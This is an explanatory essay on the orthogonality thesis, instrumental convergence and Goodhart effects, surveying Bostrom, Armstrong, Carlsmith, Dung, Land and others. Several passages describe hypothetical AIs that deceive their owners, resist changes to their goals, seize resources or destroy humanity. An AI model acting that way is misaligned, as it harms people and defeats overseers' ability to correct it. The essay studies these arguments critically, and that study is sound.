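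In an online discussion of the orthogonality thesis, one participant suggested measuring alignment by applying tau to two agents' rankings of all possible states of the world. Another replied that rankings don't measure how strongly each agent cares. If the AI's utilities were −2, −4, 9 and −3, its ranking would be unchanged and tau would still be 0, but the cosine would fall to about −0.21 because the AI would care about little except getting the car park.

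Both measures also depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add a chemical spill that makes the town uninhabitable, and both the resident and the AI give it −20. The cosine rises from 0 to about 0.94 and tau rises to 0.4, but the AI still builds the car park. A company could therefore make its AI look more aligned by adding disasters that everybody wants to avoid.

This gives a more specific reason for the complaint that spatial words don't suit goals. A list of outcomes does provide directions, but the angle between two goals depends largely on which outcomes someone chooses to list. Giving up geometric language might still do more harm than good, because people rely on it so much to think about abstract things. It is more practical to ask anyone who calls two goals orthogonal which outcomes they have in mind.

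### Opposed goals

An AI with utilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3 would have goals exactly opposed to the resident's and would build the scrapyard. They would have nothing to negotiate about, since any change that raised one's utility would lower the other's by the same amount.

The resident has more scope to make a deal with the orthogonal AI. The AI gives the park a utility of 1, which is above its average, and the park is her favourite. If the AI needed her consent, or if she had something to offer in return, they might well agree on the park.

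Complete opposition to human values would also be unlikely to arise by accident. An AI that wanted exactly what people least want would have to represent human values almost perfectly and then reverse them, which makes it about as narrow a target as perfect agreement. A sign error in its objective might produce such an AI, but an AI with unrelated goals can much more easily become an opponent by competing with people for scarce resources.

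### How indifference becomes conflict

Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and a gardener wants only gardens. If we describe each outcome by its number of paperclips and its number of gardens, the AI's goal is the vector (1, 0) and the gardener's is (0, 1), which are at right angles. If each can make zero to ten of what they want, and their supplies are separate, then all 121 combinations are possible and the correlation between their utilities across those combinations is 0. Neither has any reason to care what the other does, because it doesn't change how much they can make themselves.

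Suppose they now share a single pile of ten units of material, each enough for one clip or one garden. If they use up the pile, there are eleven outcomes, from ten clips and no gardens to ten gardens and no clips. Each extra clip means one fewer garden, so the cosine over the feasible outcomes is −1, the same as if the AI wanted as few gardens as possible.

| What the situation allows | Cosine over the feasible outcomes |
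|---|---|
| Separate supplies, zero to ten of each | 0 |
| Ten shared units, some of which may go unused | −0.5 |
| Ten shared units, all of them used | −1 |
| Every garden feeds a worker who makes one clip | +1 |

The AI's final goal is the same in every row. Bostrom describes an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which moves from the bottom row to the one above it. It cooperates with people as long as that gets it more digits. Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity.

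*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds this dependence on circumstances into its measure. It projects two reward functions onto the space of behaviour that the environment permits, then takes the angle between them. Projecting the clip and garden arrows onto the line of outcomes that use exactly ten units, for example, makes them point in opposite directions.

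Opposition caused by scarcity is still different from hatred. An agent that hated gardens would burn them even if it had all the material it wanted. The clip-making AI would leave gardens alone if they contained nothing it could use, so the conflict would end if clips and gardens required different materials.

### Why unrelated goals might need the same things

It may be hard to give AIs and people separate supplies of resources. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom avoided the word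 because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to fill in a tax return, for example, but they don't normally have a drive to do it.

Resources matter most in the example of the clips and gardens. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, so the two agents would be drawing on the same supply. Even an AI with a modest goal might use a lot of resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it could keep using resources to recheck its count for as long as it had no better use for them. Bostrom also notes that humans are potential threats to such an agent and are made of material it could use.

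Bostrom allows for important exceptions. Agents without the technology to gather resources easily may find that expansion isn't worth the effort. An agent that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken everything. And an AI that suspects other powerful AIs exist has strategic reasons for caution, which he says we don't fully understand.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad separates the claim that power would be useful for most goals from the claim that most agents would pursue it. Predictions of catastrophe require a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that placed slightly too much value on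 people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it isn't obvious why it would want to take over the world.

The paperclip AI has no such scruples because it has only one goal. The bank example is therefore reassuring only to the extent that real AIs will have other goals that hold them back.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically. As Thorstad presents it, their theorem concerns shuffling the values an agent assigns to possible states. For example, if an agent has one way of being switched off and five ways of staying on, and values all six differently, a random shuffle gives the highest value to "off" only one time in six, so in this sense most goals favour staying on.

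Thorstad objects that agents don't get their goals by shuffling. He could help an old woman across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her, but the number of bad options doesn't make him more likely to choose one. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents would then choose to count sheep. If they would, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as one outcome, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

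Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, has argued that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. These objections don't refute the overlap in needs, but together they weaken the inference that it would lead to war.

### When nearly parallel goals fail

People can also be harmed when the angle between their goals and an AI's is small. Suppose a woman gives each of outcomes 1 to 100 a utility equal to its number, and gives outcome 101 a utility of 0. An AI has the same utilities, except that it gives outcome 101 a utility of 101. The correlation between their utilities is about 0.94, and they rank 98 percent of pairs the same way, but the AI's first choice is her worst outcome.

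How badly this turns out for her depends on how thoroughly the AI searches. Suppose it looks at a random selection of the outcomes and picks its favourite:

| Number of outcomes the AI considers | Average value to the woman |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 9 | 83 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 101 | 0 |

A little searching by the AI helps her, because its favourite of nine outcomes is usually one she also likes. Beyond nine, the growing chance that it finds outcome 101 outweighs the benefit. When the AI considers fifty outcomes, she does no better than if it had picked one at random.

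This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A student who studies for an exam usually learns something, but a student under enough pressure may find it easier to cheat.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial worlds, such as a grid of squares that an agent moves across. They generated two reward functions at random, called one the true reward, and blended it with the other to make proxies at various angles to the true reward. Then they optimised the proxies with increasing intensity. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell back from its peak.

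Their explanation is geometric. Someone crossing a fenced field who is told to go north-east, but should go north, makes progress at first. When she reaches the northern fence, she can only keep following her instructions by turning east, and if the fence slants she may even move back south. Optimisation likewise moves behaviour in the proxy's direction until the behaviour reaches the limit of what is possible. Further optimisation then moves it along that limit, possibly away from the true goal. This becomes more likely as optimisation increases or as the angle between the proxy and the true goal widens.

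If developers know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, they can calculate when to stop optimizing the proxy. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of environment. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than developers assumed. Nobody knows the angle between a language model's goals and a person's, so the rule is hard to apply to language models, where people would most want it.

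Skalse and colleagues proved that when two reward functions are close enough on their measure, there is a limit to how much anyone can lose by optimising the wrong one. But how close they need to be depends on the available choices. If we extend the woman's example to 10,001 outcomes, with a single error at the top as before, the correlation rises above 0.999, but the AI still picks her worst outcome.

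### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values have several parts, and that losing certain parts, even just one, could make the future worthless. For example, people who never felt bored might spend eternity repeating the same perfect experience. A future without consciousness might contain flourishing creatures that feel nothing.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. The closest thing to a formal version he has seen is "extremal Goodhart". Two utility functions may agree over the limited range of situations where people have compared them, but a powerful AI searches a much larger range, where they may no longer agree. The outcome it ranks highest would then be no better by human standards than one picked at random.

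At that point nearly parallel goals have become orthogonal. Goals drawn at random would start out that way, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, as Karwowski and colleagues note. With a million outcomes on the list, the cosine would typically be about 0.001. The prediction that "AI goals will be at right angles to human values" is reasonable only in this sense, and it depends on the doubtful assumption that goals are drawn at random.

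A random outcome for the empty lot would be, on average, a mediocre use of the land. But a random arrangement of all the matter within reach would almost certainly contain no people, or anything else they care about. The cosine does not measure how bad the typical outcome is, because subtracting the average sets that outcome to zero.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, and he thinks its defenders need to say much more about when and why the agreement would break down. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's objection that image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, even though human faces are fragile in the sense that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human value, which may not be the kind of mistake that training produces.

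This is a good objection to the idea that any small error ruins everything, but it is less reassuring about an AI that optimises hard. A face generator produces typical faces and doesn't search every possible image for the one it scores highest. In the woman's example, a typical choice by the AI would also be fine.

If small differences in values are so dangerous, they should be dangerous between people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily accept endless bliss in a simulated world, which Yudkowsky counts as a loss of nearly everything that matters. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines share several stops, but after West Oakland one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they might build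 very different universes.

One possible reply is that people's values would converge if they thought about them for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they had the power. If so, a small angle between two sets of values isn't always fatal, and studying why might help us learn which differences between AIs and people are dangerous.

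### Parallel, orthogonal and "aligned to"

The everyday geometric sense of "parallel" is misleading in two ways when applied to goals. Parallel lines never meet, which suggests that agents with parallel goals keep out of each other's way, although they would often work together. Also, a line has no front or back, unlike an arrow. The two carriageways of a motorway are parallel even though their traffic runs in opposite directions, so "parallel" could describe perfect opponents as well as perfect allies.

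Orthogonal goals can still conflict, even though the term suggests mutual indifference. A driver heading north and a driver heading east don't disagree about where to go, but they can collide where their roads cross.

Goals described in the same words aren't necessarily parallel either. In an example of Carlsmith's, Bob is an egoist who wants good things for Bob, and Sally wants the same good things for Sally. They could describe their goals identically and still fight over the last slice of cake. An AI that copied Bob's selfishness perfectly would want the slice for itself, whereas an AI aligned with Bob would want Bob to have it.

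"Aligned to" also implies which side should adjust, as when a carpenter aligns a shelf to a wall. Parallel and orthogonal are symmetric relations, and the cosine is the same whichever agent we name first. We therefore can't tell from the angle whether an AI learned people's goals or changed them to match its own, which is the worry behind Großmann's "performative target shift".

### What the angle leaves out

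Most obviously, these categories leave out power, and without power even a badly misaligned AI is no great danger. Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem may be less about values than about the balance of power. People have never had identical utility functions, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and rivals stop any of them from becoming a dictator. He warns that having many AIs instead of one wouldn't necessarily help, because people would probably do badly if AIs that cared nothing for them held nearly all the power.

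A reader who replied to Carlsmith questioned whether adding powerful agents with different values generally makes everyone else worse off. If it did, population growth would be bad for each of us, since every new person has their own goals. The reader doubted that life would be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every difference in values as a threat. But new people are born helpless and grow up within existing societies. The reader also conceded that warlike AIs, or AIs that united against humans, could be different.

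The angle between two utilities also leaves out how an agent gets what it wants. The resident might want the park but refuse to forge planning documents for it. We could include such limits by splitting "park" into "park by honest means" and "park by forgery", but then the list would have to include every possible method, even those nobody has thought of.

Goals can also change, even though an agent usually has reason to protect them. Bostrom gives some exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, and people who decide to have a child may expect to value the child in ways they don't yet. A measurement of how an AI's goals relate to human values therefore describes only the goals it has at the time.

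Finally, an AI's goals usually have to be compared with those of more than one person. Suppose a hundred people have unrelated goals, all at right angles to one another. If an AI gave these goals equal weight, its own goals would have a cosine of only 0.1 with each person's, an angle of about 84 degrees. To any one of them, the AI would look almost indifferent. Real people share many wants, such as staying alive, so the actual angles would be smaller. But the AI could still come closer to one person's goals only by giving less weight to those of the other ninety-nine.

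## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

The angle between an AI's goals and a person's depends on what each of them wants, not on how intelligent the AI is. If high intelligence ruled out certain goals, however, people could count on very capable machines not to have them. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, high intelligence rules out hardly any goals.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are logically possible, not which would be easy to build. He still made exceptions for goals that need more memory than a simple mind has, and for goals, such as becoming stupid, that would undermine the agent's intelligence.

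Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in *General purpose intelligence* (2013), but admits that, "taken literally", it is false. For example, an agent can't impress people who want it to be much less efficient and also stay efficient. An agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was couldn't function at all. Armstrong sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, and argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

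Bostrom meant the thesis partly as a warning against picturing AIs as people. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that a woman who attracted human readers would attract an insect too. Someone who expects any intelligent machine to find paperclips boring may likewise be assuming that it shares human tastes.

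### Planning for any purpose

In the standard model from decision theory, an intelligent agent gives each possible action a score:

expected utility of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action × utility of the outcome)

The probabilities describe how the world works, and the utilities describe what the agent wants. If we change only the utilities, the new agent predicts events just as well as the old one but acts differently. For example, a car's navigation system finds the fastest route to a hospital as readily as the fastest route to a house the driver plans to burgle.

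Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true when builders write the utility function of an AI based on this model, since they could have written a different one. He also cites AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows that even unlimited intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goal. Brains and neural networks are harder cases, because they have no obvious part that someone could replace to change the goal.

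An older argument is based on the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and anyone who claims that none could want paperclips has to be right about every one. Arbital uses this argument to discourage people from treating "AI" as a foreign tribe and asking what it wants. But the same entry says the argument would equally support the possibility of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, which we would expect to be bad at engineering.

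According to the planning argument, a strange goal doesn't impair an agent's reasoning the way a false belief does. An agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will miscount its paperclips, but one that only wants paperclips can count them correctly, and it can study physics or pretend to be friendly whenever that would help it make more.

### An alien who pays for paperclips

Yudkowsky makes the point with a story in Arbital's entry. Suppose an alien came to Earth and credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out what to do. We would build factories, mine iron, and keep eating, because starving people make few paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, and they would be no harder to answer without the payment.

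Arbital draws a weak and a strong conclusion from this. Weak orthogonality is the claim that such an agent is possible. Strong orthogonality adds that the agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because pursuing a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Some goals are impossible for anyone, however well paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

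Suppose an agent could want only paperclips if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and only then. Suppose the blind spot also damaged its reasoning about other things. Humans working for the alien would then outthink the agent, so strong orthogonality would be false, though weak orthogonality could still be true.

The alien story alone doesn't exclude this possibility. People who take the alien's money want it for ordinary human reasons, so the story shows that a human mind can plan for paperclips, but not that a mind could function with no other goal. Arbital adds a story in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become benevolent. A commenter replied that this shows only that such agents would try to keep their goals, not that they could become arbitrarily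 powerful while doing so.

Paul Christiano also objected in the comments, mainly to Yudkowsky's 99 percent confidence in the thesis. He suggested that a large AI might have to work constantly to stop parts of itself from spreading at the expense of its overall goal, and that an AI whose only goal was influence could save some of that effort. He didn't think a small handicap would be catastrophic. In his rough model of a race between two projects whose productivity varies by luck, typically by a factor of two, a project with a 5 percent handicap still wins about 48 percent of the time.

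Christiano thought that if there were a goal an efficient AI couldn't have, it was much more likely to be human values than paperclips. If he is right, and the orthogonality thesis is false, it could be impossible to build a powerful AI with good goals, although people sometimes argue against the thesis as if its falsehood would make AI safe.

### Hume, and doing without him

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. For example, the belief that it is raining leads someone to take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, without acquiring any particular goal.

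Many philosophers think he was wrong. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post on Bostrom's later book, sets out the "motivating belief objection". According to this objection, certain true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, so a superintelligence must have some goals and can't have others.

Bostrom therefore describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false:

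- An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do, much as a smoker may be moved by the dangers of smoking and light a cigarette anyway.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the motivating beliefs. It could master chemistry and military strategy and never form an opinion about what is good.
- Engineers might build a system so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to human beliefs or desires, but which still steers effectively towards a given goal.

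The blog post argues that a committed believer in moral facts would probably reject the first possibility, an overriding desire, because they would hold that moral beliefs are the stronger motive. It argues that the second possibility is harder to refute, because an agent can be good at getting what it wants without having true beliefs about everything. The post includes little about the alien system beyond the comment that one is hard to imagine.

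The thesis holds if any one of these possibilities is real. Bostrom shows that each might be, but this establishes only that refuting Hume wouldn't be enough to refute the thesis.

Arbital's argument relies on even less of Hume. The question "How many paperclips will this plan produce?" doesn't contain "ought", "better" or any similar word, so an agent could answer it and act on the answer without settling whether facts ever imply an "ought".

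### Armstrong's argument in three steps

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong tries to avoid the philosophy of motivation and asks what sort of AI somebody could program. He first considers agents that could exist at all, then human-level AIs that people could build, then superintelligent ones.

Armstrong lists what a critic must believe to claim that no efficient AI with a given goal could exist. The critic must believe that a human society trying to design one would be bound to fail, even if it badly wanted to succeed and had a million years and enormous resources. The critic must also believe that a being with unlimited intelligence would fail. Armstrong considers these extraordinarily strong claims, and they do seem hard to believe for a goal like making paperclips.

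For human-level AI, Armstrong starts with the variety of human goals. Saints, serial killers and conceptual artists have all existed, and if we can build a human-level AI at all, we can presumably build one with goals like theirs. Humans have an even wider range of instrumental goals. A man with a gun to his head will put all his intelligence into nearly any task, and Armstrong proposes an AI that works on the same principle. A simple part of it measures progress towards the goal and threatens to erase the intelligent part if there isn't enough.

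This machine may not have the goal in the relevant sense, because the only goal of its reasoning part is survival. Armstrong counts it because, on his loose definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. That definition is enough if we are worried about what the machine will do, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a final goal has to be a goal of the reasoning part.

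Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis for superintelligent AI. "Incompleteness" means that no superintelligence we could build would have goals in certain large categories. "Convergence" means that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals, even if their designers knew about this and did everything they could to prevent it. On convergence, Armstrong repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

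His best argument here involves an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world:

1. Suppose that people can build an oracle.
2. They connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is paperclips.
3. The human-level AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took each of several actions.
4. It takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips.
5. The combined system is a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

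A critic therefore has to say that oracles are impossible, or that the ability to predict consequences disappears when the wrong sort of agent uses it. The critic could support the first claim by arguing that nothing can predict the world that well without having goals, which might interfere with its answers. This is coherent, but it is a claim about how minds work and needs evidence.

Armstrong admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness than against convergence, and that they don't prove the thesis for AIs we could build. But they do make it hard to believe that intelligence leads every machine to the same goals.

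### Would a superintelligence see what is right?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if they are right, a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. If it was rational, it would then pursue pleasure. The essay considers several replies and puts the probability that the thesis is true at about 50 percent.

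The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), examines a more precise version by Olle Häggström. This version assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view called moral internalism. If all three assumptions are true, a superintelligence would seem bound to have some motivation to act morally.

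Moral realism and internalism are both respectable positions. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism. At most 41 percent could therefore have held both, and the true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

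Dung replies that internalism is a claim about when we should call something a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers about duty and give her students good advice, but be completely unmoved by any of it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist. They say that when she calls lying wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she is only using the word the way other people do. Nobody would conclude that she was stupid. If a superintelligence told us that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could also say that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

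This is a convincing answer to the argument from internalism. Many internalists also hold weaker versions of the view, on which moral judgements motivate only psychologically normal people, or motivate only until something else outweighs them. An AI might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might well outweigh its moral judgements.

It also follows that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't be evidence against moral realism. Arbital points out that such a machine doesn't disagree with us about the value of human life, because it never considers the question. We could learn from its behaviour how to get more paperclips, but not what is right.

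The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses, suggests a connection between intelligence and morality that doesn't depend on internalism. Learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may depend on the same abilities as learning to respond to its other features. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. Dung answers that understanding morality is different from caring about it. But Railton's suggestion is about what usually develops together, and it could be true even if an intelligent machine without morals were possible.

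### Future Tuesdays and the cost of a thin definition

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains like anyone else, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as he does on any other day. But when he plans ahead, he would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the slightest pain on a Wednesday.

Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a position on that, because his thesis is about intelligence, which he defines as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The man could have all of these skills and use them to find the best surgeon in the country and negotiate an excellent price. He may lack sensitivity to good reasons, but Bostrom's definition doesn't include that.

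Bostrom answers the moral realist in the same way. Even if every fully rational agent would understand moral facts and obey them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack something else that full rationality requires. This reply depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". If the word included choosing worthwhile goals, a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer would be a contradiction.

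Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this definition undermines the standard argument for AI risk, which they say uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that a superintelligence will escape human control, they mean *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. When they say it could have any goal, they mean *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between these two claims.

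Müller and Cannon don't think using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would make the argument work. A generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans sometimes do, so orthogonality would need new arguments. An agent with only instrumental intelligence might not be dangerous. For example, the program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but has no information about the world beyond the board.

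The second half of this dilemma is weaker. An instrumental intelligence needn't be confined to one game. An AI that could invent weapons, run companies and deceive its overseers would be dangerous whatever we called these abilities. Arbital similarly argues that an agent able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, would be no less powerful if we defined "intelligent" to exclude it.

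The first half is harder to answer. Dung replies that a superintelligence could be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them, because the change would be a loss by its present goals. But humans sometimes change theirs. Dung suggests comparing an AI's final goal to basic human drives such as breathing and eating, which we don't revise. The comparison isn't very persuasive, because people on hunger strike refuse food for a cause. Dung's other reply is that the processes that give AI systems their goals may be separate from their reasoning in a way that isn't true of humans. That could be correct, but it is an empirical claim about how people build AI.

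Bostrom is free to define intelligence as he does, but his thesis then leaves open whether the skills that would make an AI powerful tend to come with other abilities, such as questioning its own goals.

### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

People use "orthogonal" in this debate to make three different claims. Weak orthogonality means that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. Strong orthogonality means that the pairing adds no extra difficulty. Statistical independence means that, among the AIs people build, knowing how intelligent one is doesn't help you predict its goal.

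One way to make strong orthogonality precise is to ask how long a computer program would have to be to produce the agent:

length of the agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

Suppose a planner takes a million bits to write, a paperclip goal takes a thousand, and joining them takes a hundred. If strong orthogonality is true, the agent should take about 1,001,100 bits. If it needed another 50,000 bits to keep it from abandoning its goal, strong orthogonality would be false, but weak orthogonality would still be true because the agent would exist.

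*Orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by the writer Beren that many trained systems don't keep their picture of the world, their goals and their planning in separate parts. They learn responses that suit one reward, so they take less computation to run but are often useless for a different reward. Changing the goal of a finished system could therefore be difficult. However, a commenter pointed out that the usual thesis is that for any goal there is some possible AI that pursues it, which doesn't require one AI to be able to take on every goal. Training a second system from scratch for another purpose might be no harder than training the first.

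Statistical independence is about something else again. Imagine two countries that have each built a hundred AIs, half of them highly intelligent:

| Type of agent | Number in country A | Number in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent, wants paperclips | 40 | 5 |
| Less intelligent, wants human welfare | 10 | 45 |
| Highly intelligent, wants paperclips | 5 | 5 |
| Highly intelligent, wants human welfare | 45 | 45 |

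Every pairing in the table exists in both countries, so every pairing is possible. But in country A, 90 percent of the highly intelligent AIs want human welfare, compared with 20 percent of the others. The correlation between high intelligence and wanting human welfare is about 0.70. Intelligence and goals are therefore not statistically independent there, yet weak orthogonality still holds. It would also hold if we swapped the two goals in country A's column, though the correlation would then be −0.70 and the highly intelligent AIs would be the more worrying group.

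In country B, 90 percent of AIs want human welfare at both levels of intelligence, so the correlation is zero. Goals can therefore be statistically independent of intelligence even when most AIs have goals compatible with ours. Independence means only that knowing how intelligent an AI is doesn't help us guess whether its goals are foreign to ours.

Strong orthogonality would imply that an AI's intelligence and goal are statistically independent if AIs were drawn at random, with each extra bit of program halving an agent's chance of being drawn. The lengths of the intelligence and the goal add together, so their probabilities would multiply. Shorter goals would also be much more common, with a goal ten bits shorter being 1,024 times as likely. Making paperclips would therefore be a much more likely goal than the whole of human values. But developers don't pick AIs at random, so the conclusion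 doesn't carry over to real systems without an argument that training resembles such a draw.

### What the thesis adds to the case for AI risk

If weak orthogonality is true, a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee our safety. The thesis doesn't establish how likely such a superintelligence is, and the chance could be 90 percent or one in a billion.

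Under strong orthogonality, a badly motivated AI would not be handicapped by its own goals. Otherwise, we might expect good AIs to outcompete paperclip maximizers, or at least to catch them making mistakes. If intelligence and goals were statistically independent, AIs' goals would not tend to improve as they got smarter. To predict disaster, one would still have to show that most AIs start out with bad goals, as they don't in country B.

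A common complaint is that people defend weak orthogonality and then use one of the stronger claims, which critics compare to a motte and bailey. One commenter on Arbital's entry found the thesis "true-but-useless" when people defended it and "useful-but-implausible" when they relied on it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay drawing on the alternatives of Jessica Taylor and Nick Land, grants that a genius paperclip maximizer is logically possible but says that predictions of doom usually need a claim about the systems people will build.

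Armstrong admits in his paper that he can't prove his main claim for AIs we could build, so he makes a weaker one, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He seems to mean that high intelligence rules out very few goals. But a reader could easily take him to mean that it doesn't make any goal more likely than another, which his arguments don't support.

In the comments on *Orthogonality is expensive*, two readers disagreed about what role the thesis plays in the case for doom. One described a dumb AI that becomes superintelligent but keeps its silly goal. The other described an AI whose useful goal shifts slightly as the AI becomes more intelligent and ends up outside the narrow range compatible with human life. The first story depends on goals surviving a huge increase in intelligence, while the second depends on them changing in a harmful direction.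 Weak orthogonality is compatible with both stories but isn't evidence for either.

Defenders can reply that they meant only to rebut the assumption that a smarter machine must be kinder. Armstrong writes that the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. Some people need this warning. Armstrong cites the researcher András Kornai, who took seriously an argument that every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett detect an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morals.

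This reply is fair, but it defends the thesis by narrowing what the thesis can show. The thesis refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but not the claim that the two tend to go together. Armstrong mentions scientists who did or supported terrible things, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both Nazis. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Both points can be right, because a few examples show that brilliance and cruelty can coexist, but not how often they do.

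Bostrom thought we could still predict something about a superintelligence's goals. If its designers were competent, he wrote, we could predict its goals from who they were and what they wanted. A digital copy of a person's brain might keep that person's motives, unless the copying or later enhancements corrupted them. And even if we knew nothing about an AI's final goal, we could expect it to pursue some of the instrumental goals that are useful for almost any final goal.

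## Arguments that intelligence changes goals

In the usual story, the paperclip AI masters physics, deceives its owners and spreads through space while its goal stays the same. Some critics find the unchanging goal the least believable part. They think that becoming more intelligent changes what an agent wants, though they disagree about whether every agent would end up with the same goal. Unlike the moral realists, they don't expect a clever machine to discover what is right.

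### Land's diagonal

The philosopher Nick Land took the most extreme position, on the blog *Xenosystems*. He thinks an agent's goal changes as its intelligence grows, so his view would be a diagonal line on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals.

Land starts from Omohundro's "drives", such as self-preservation, which Bostrom treats as means to almost any end. Land concludes instead that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", as quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*. If a creature seems to want something else for its own sake, Land thinks it is pursuing a means that has outgrown its original use. He considers the drive to become more intelligent the most important, because he expects an AI that pursues it to outcompete any AI that puts another goal first. He doesn't claim that the result would be good for people.

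Land also rewrote the story in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. This is a harder choice, since refusing the pill to protect his present values would mean giving up the intelligence. An AI offered a major upgrade might face the same choice.

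The researcher Jessica Taylor discussed Land's ideas in *Book Review: Xenosystems* (2024). She couldn't find a precise statement of his view, so in a later essay she formulated it as the "diagonality thesis" that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She also gave the main objection to it, that the standard theory of ideal rationality requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but doesn't specify what they should be, or what starting probabilities to give claims that no evidence could test. Two perfectly rational agents could therefore have opposite goals.

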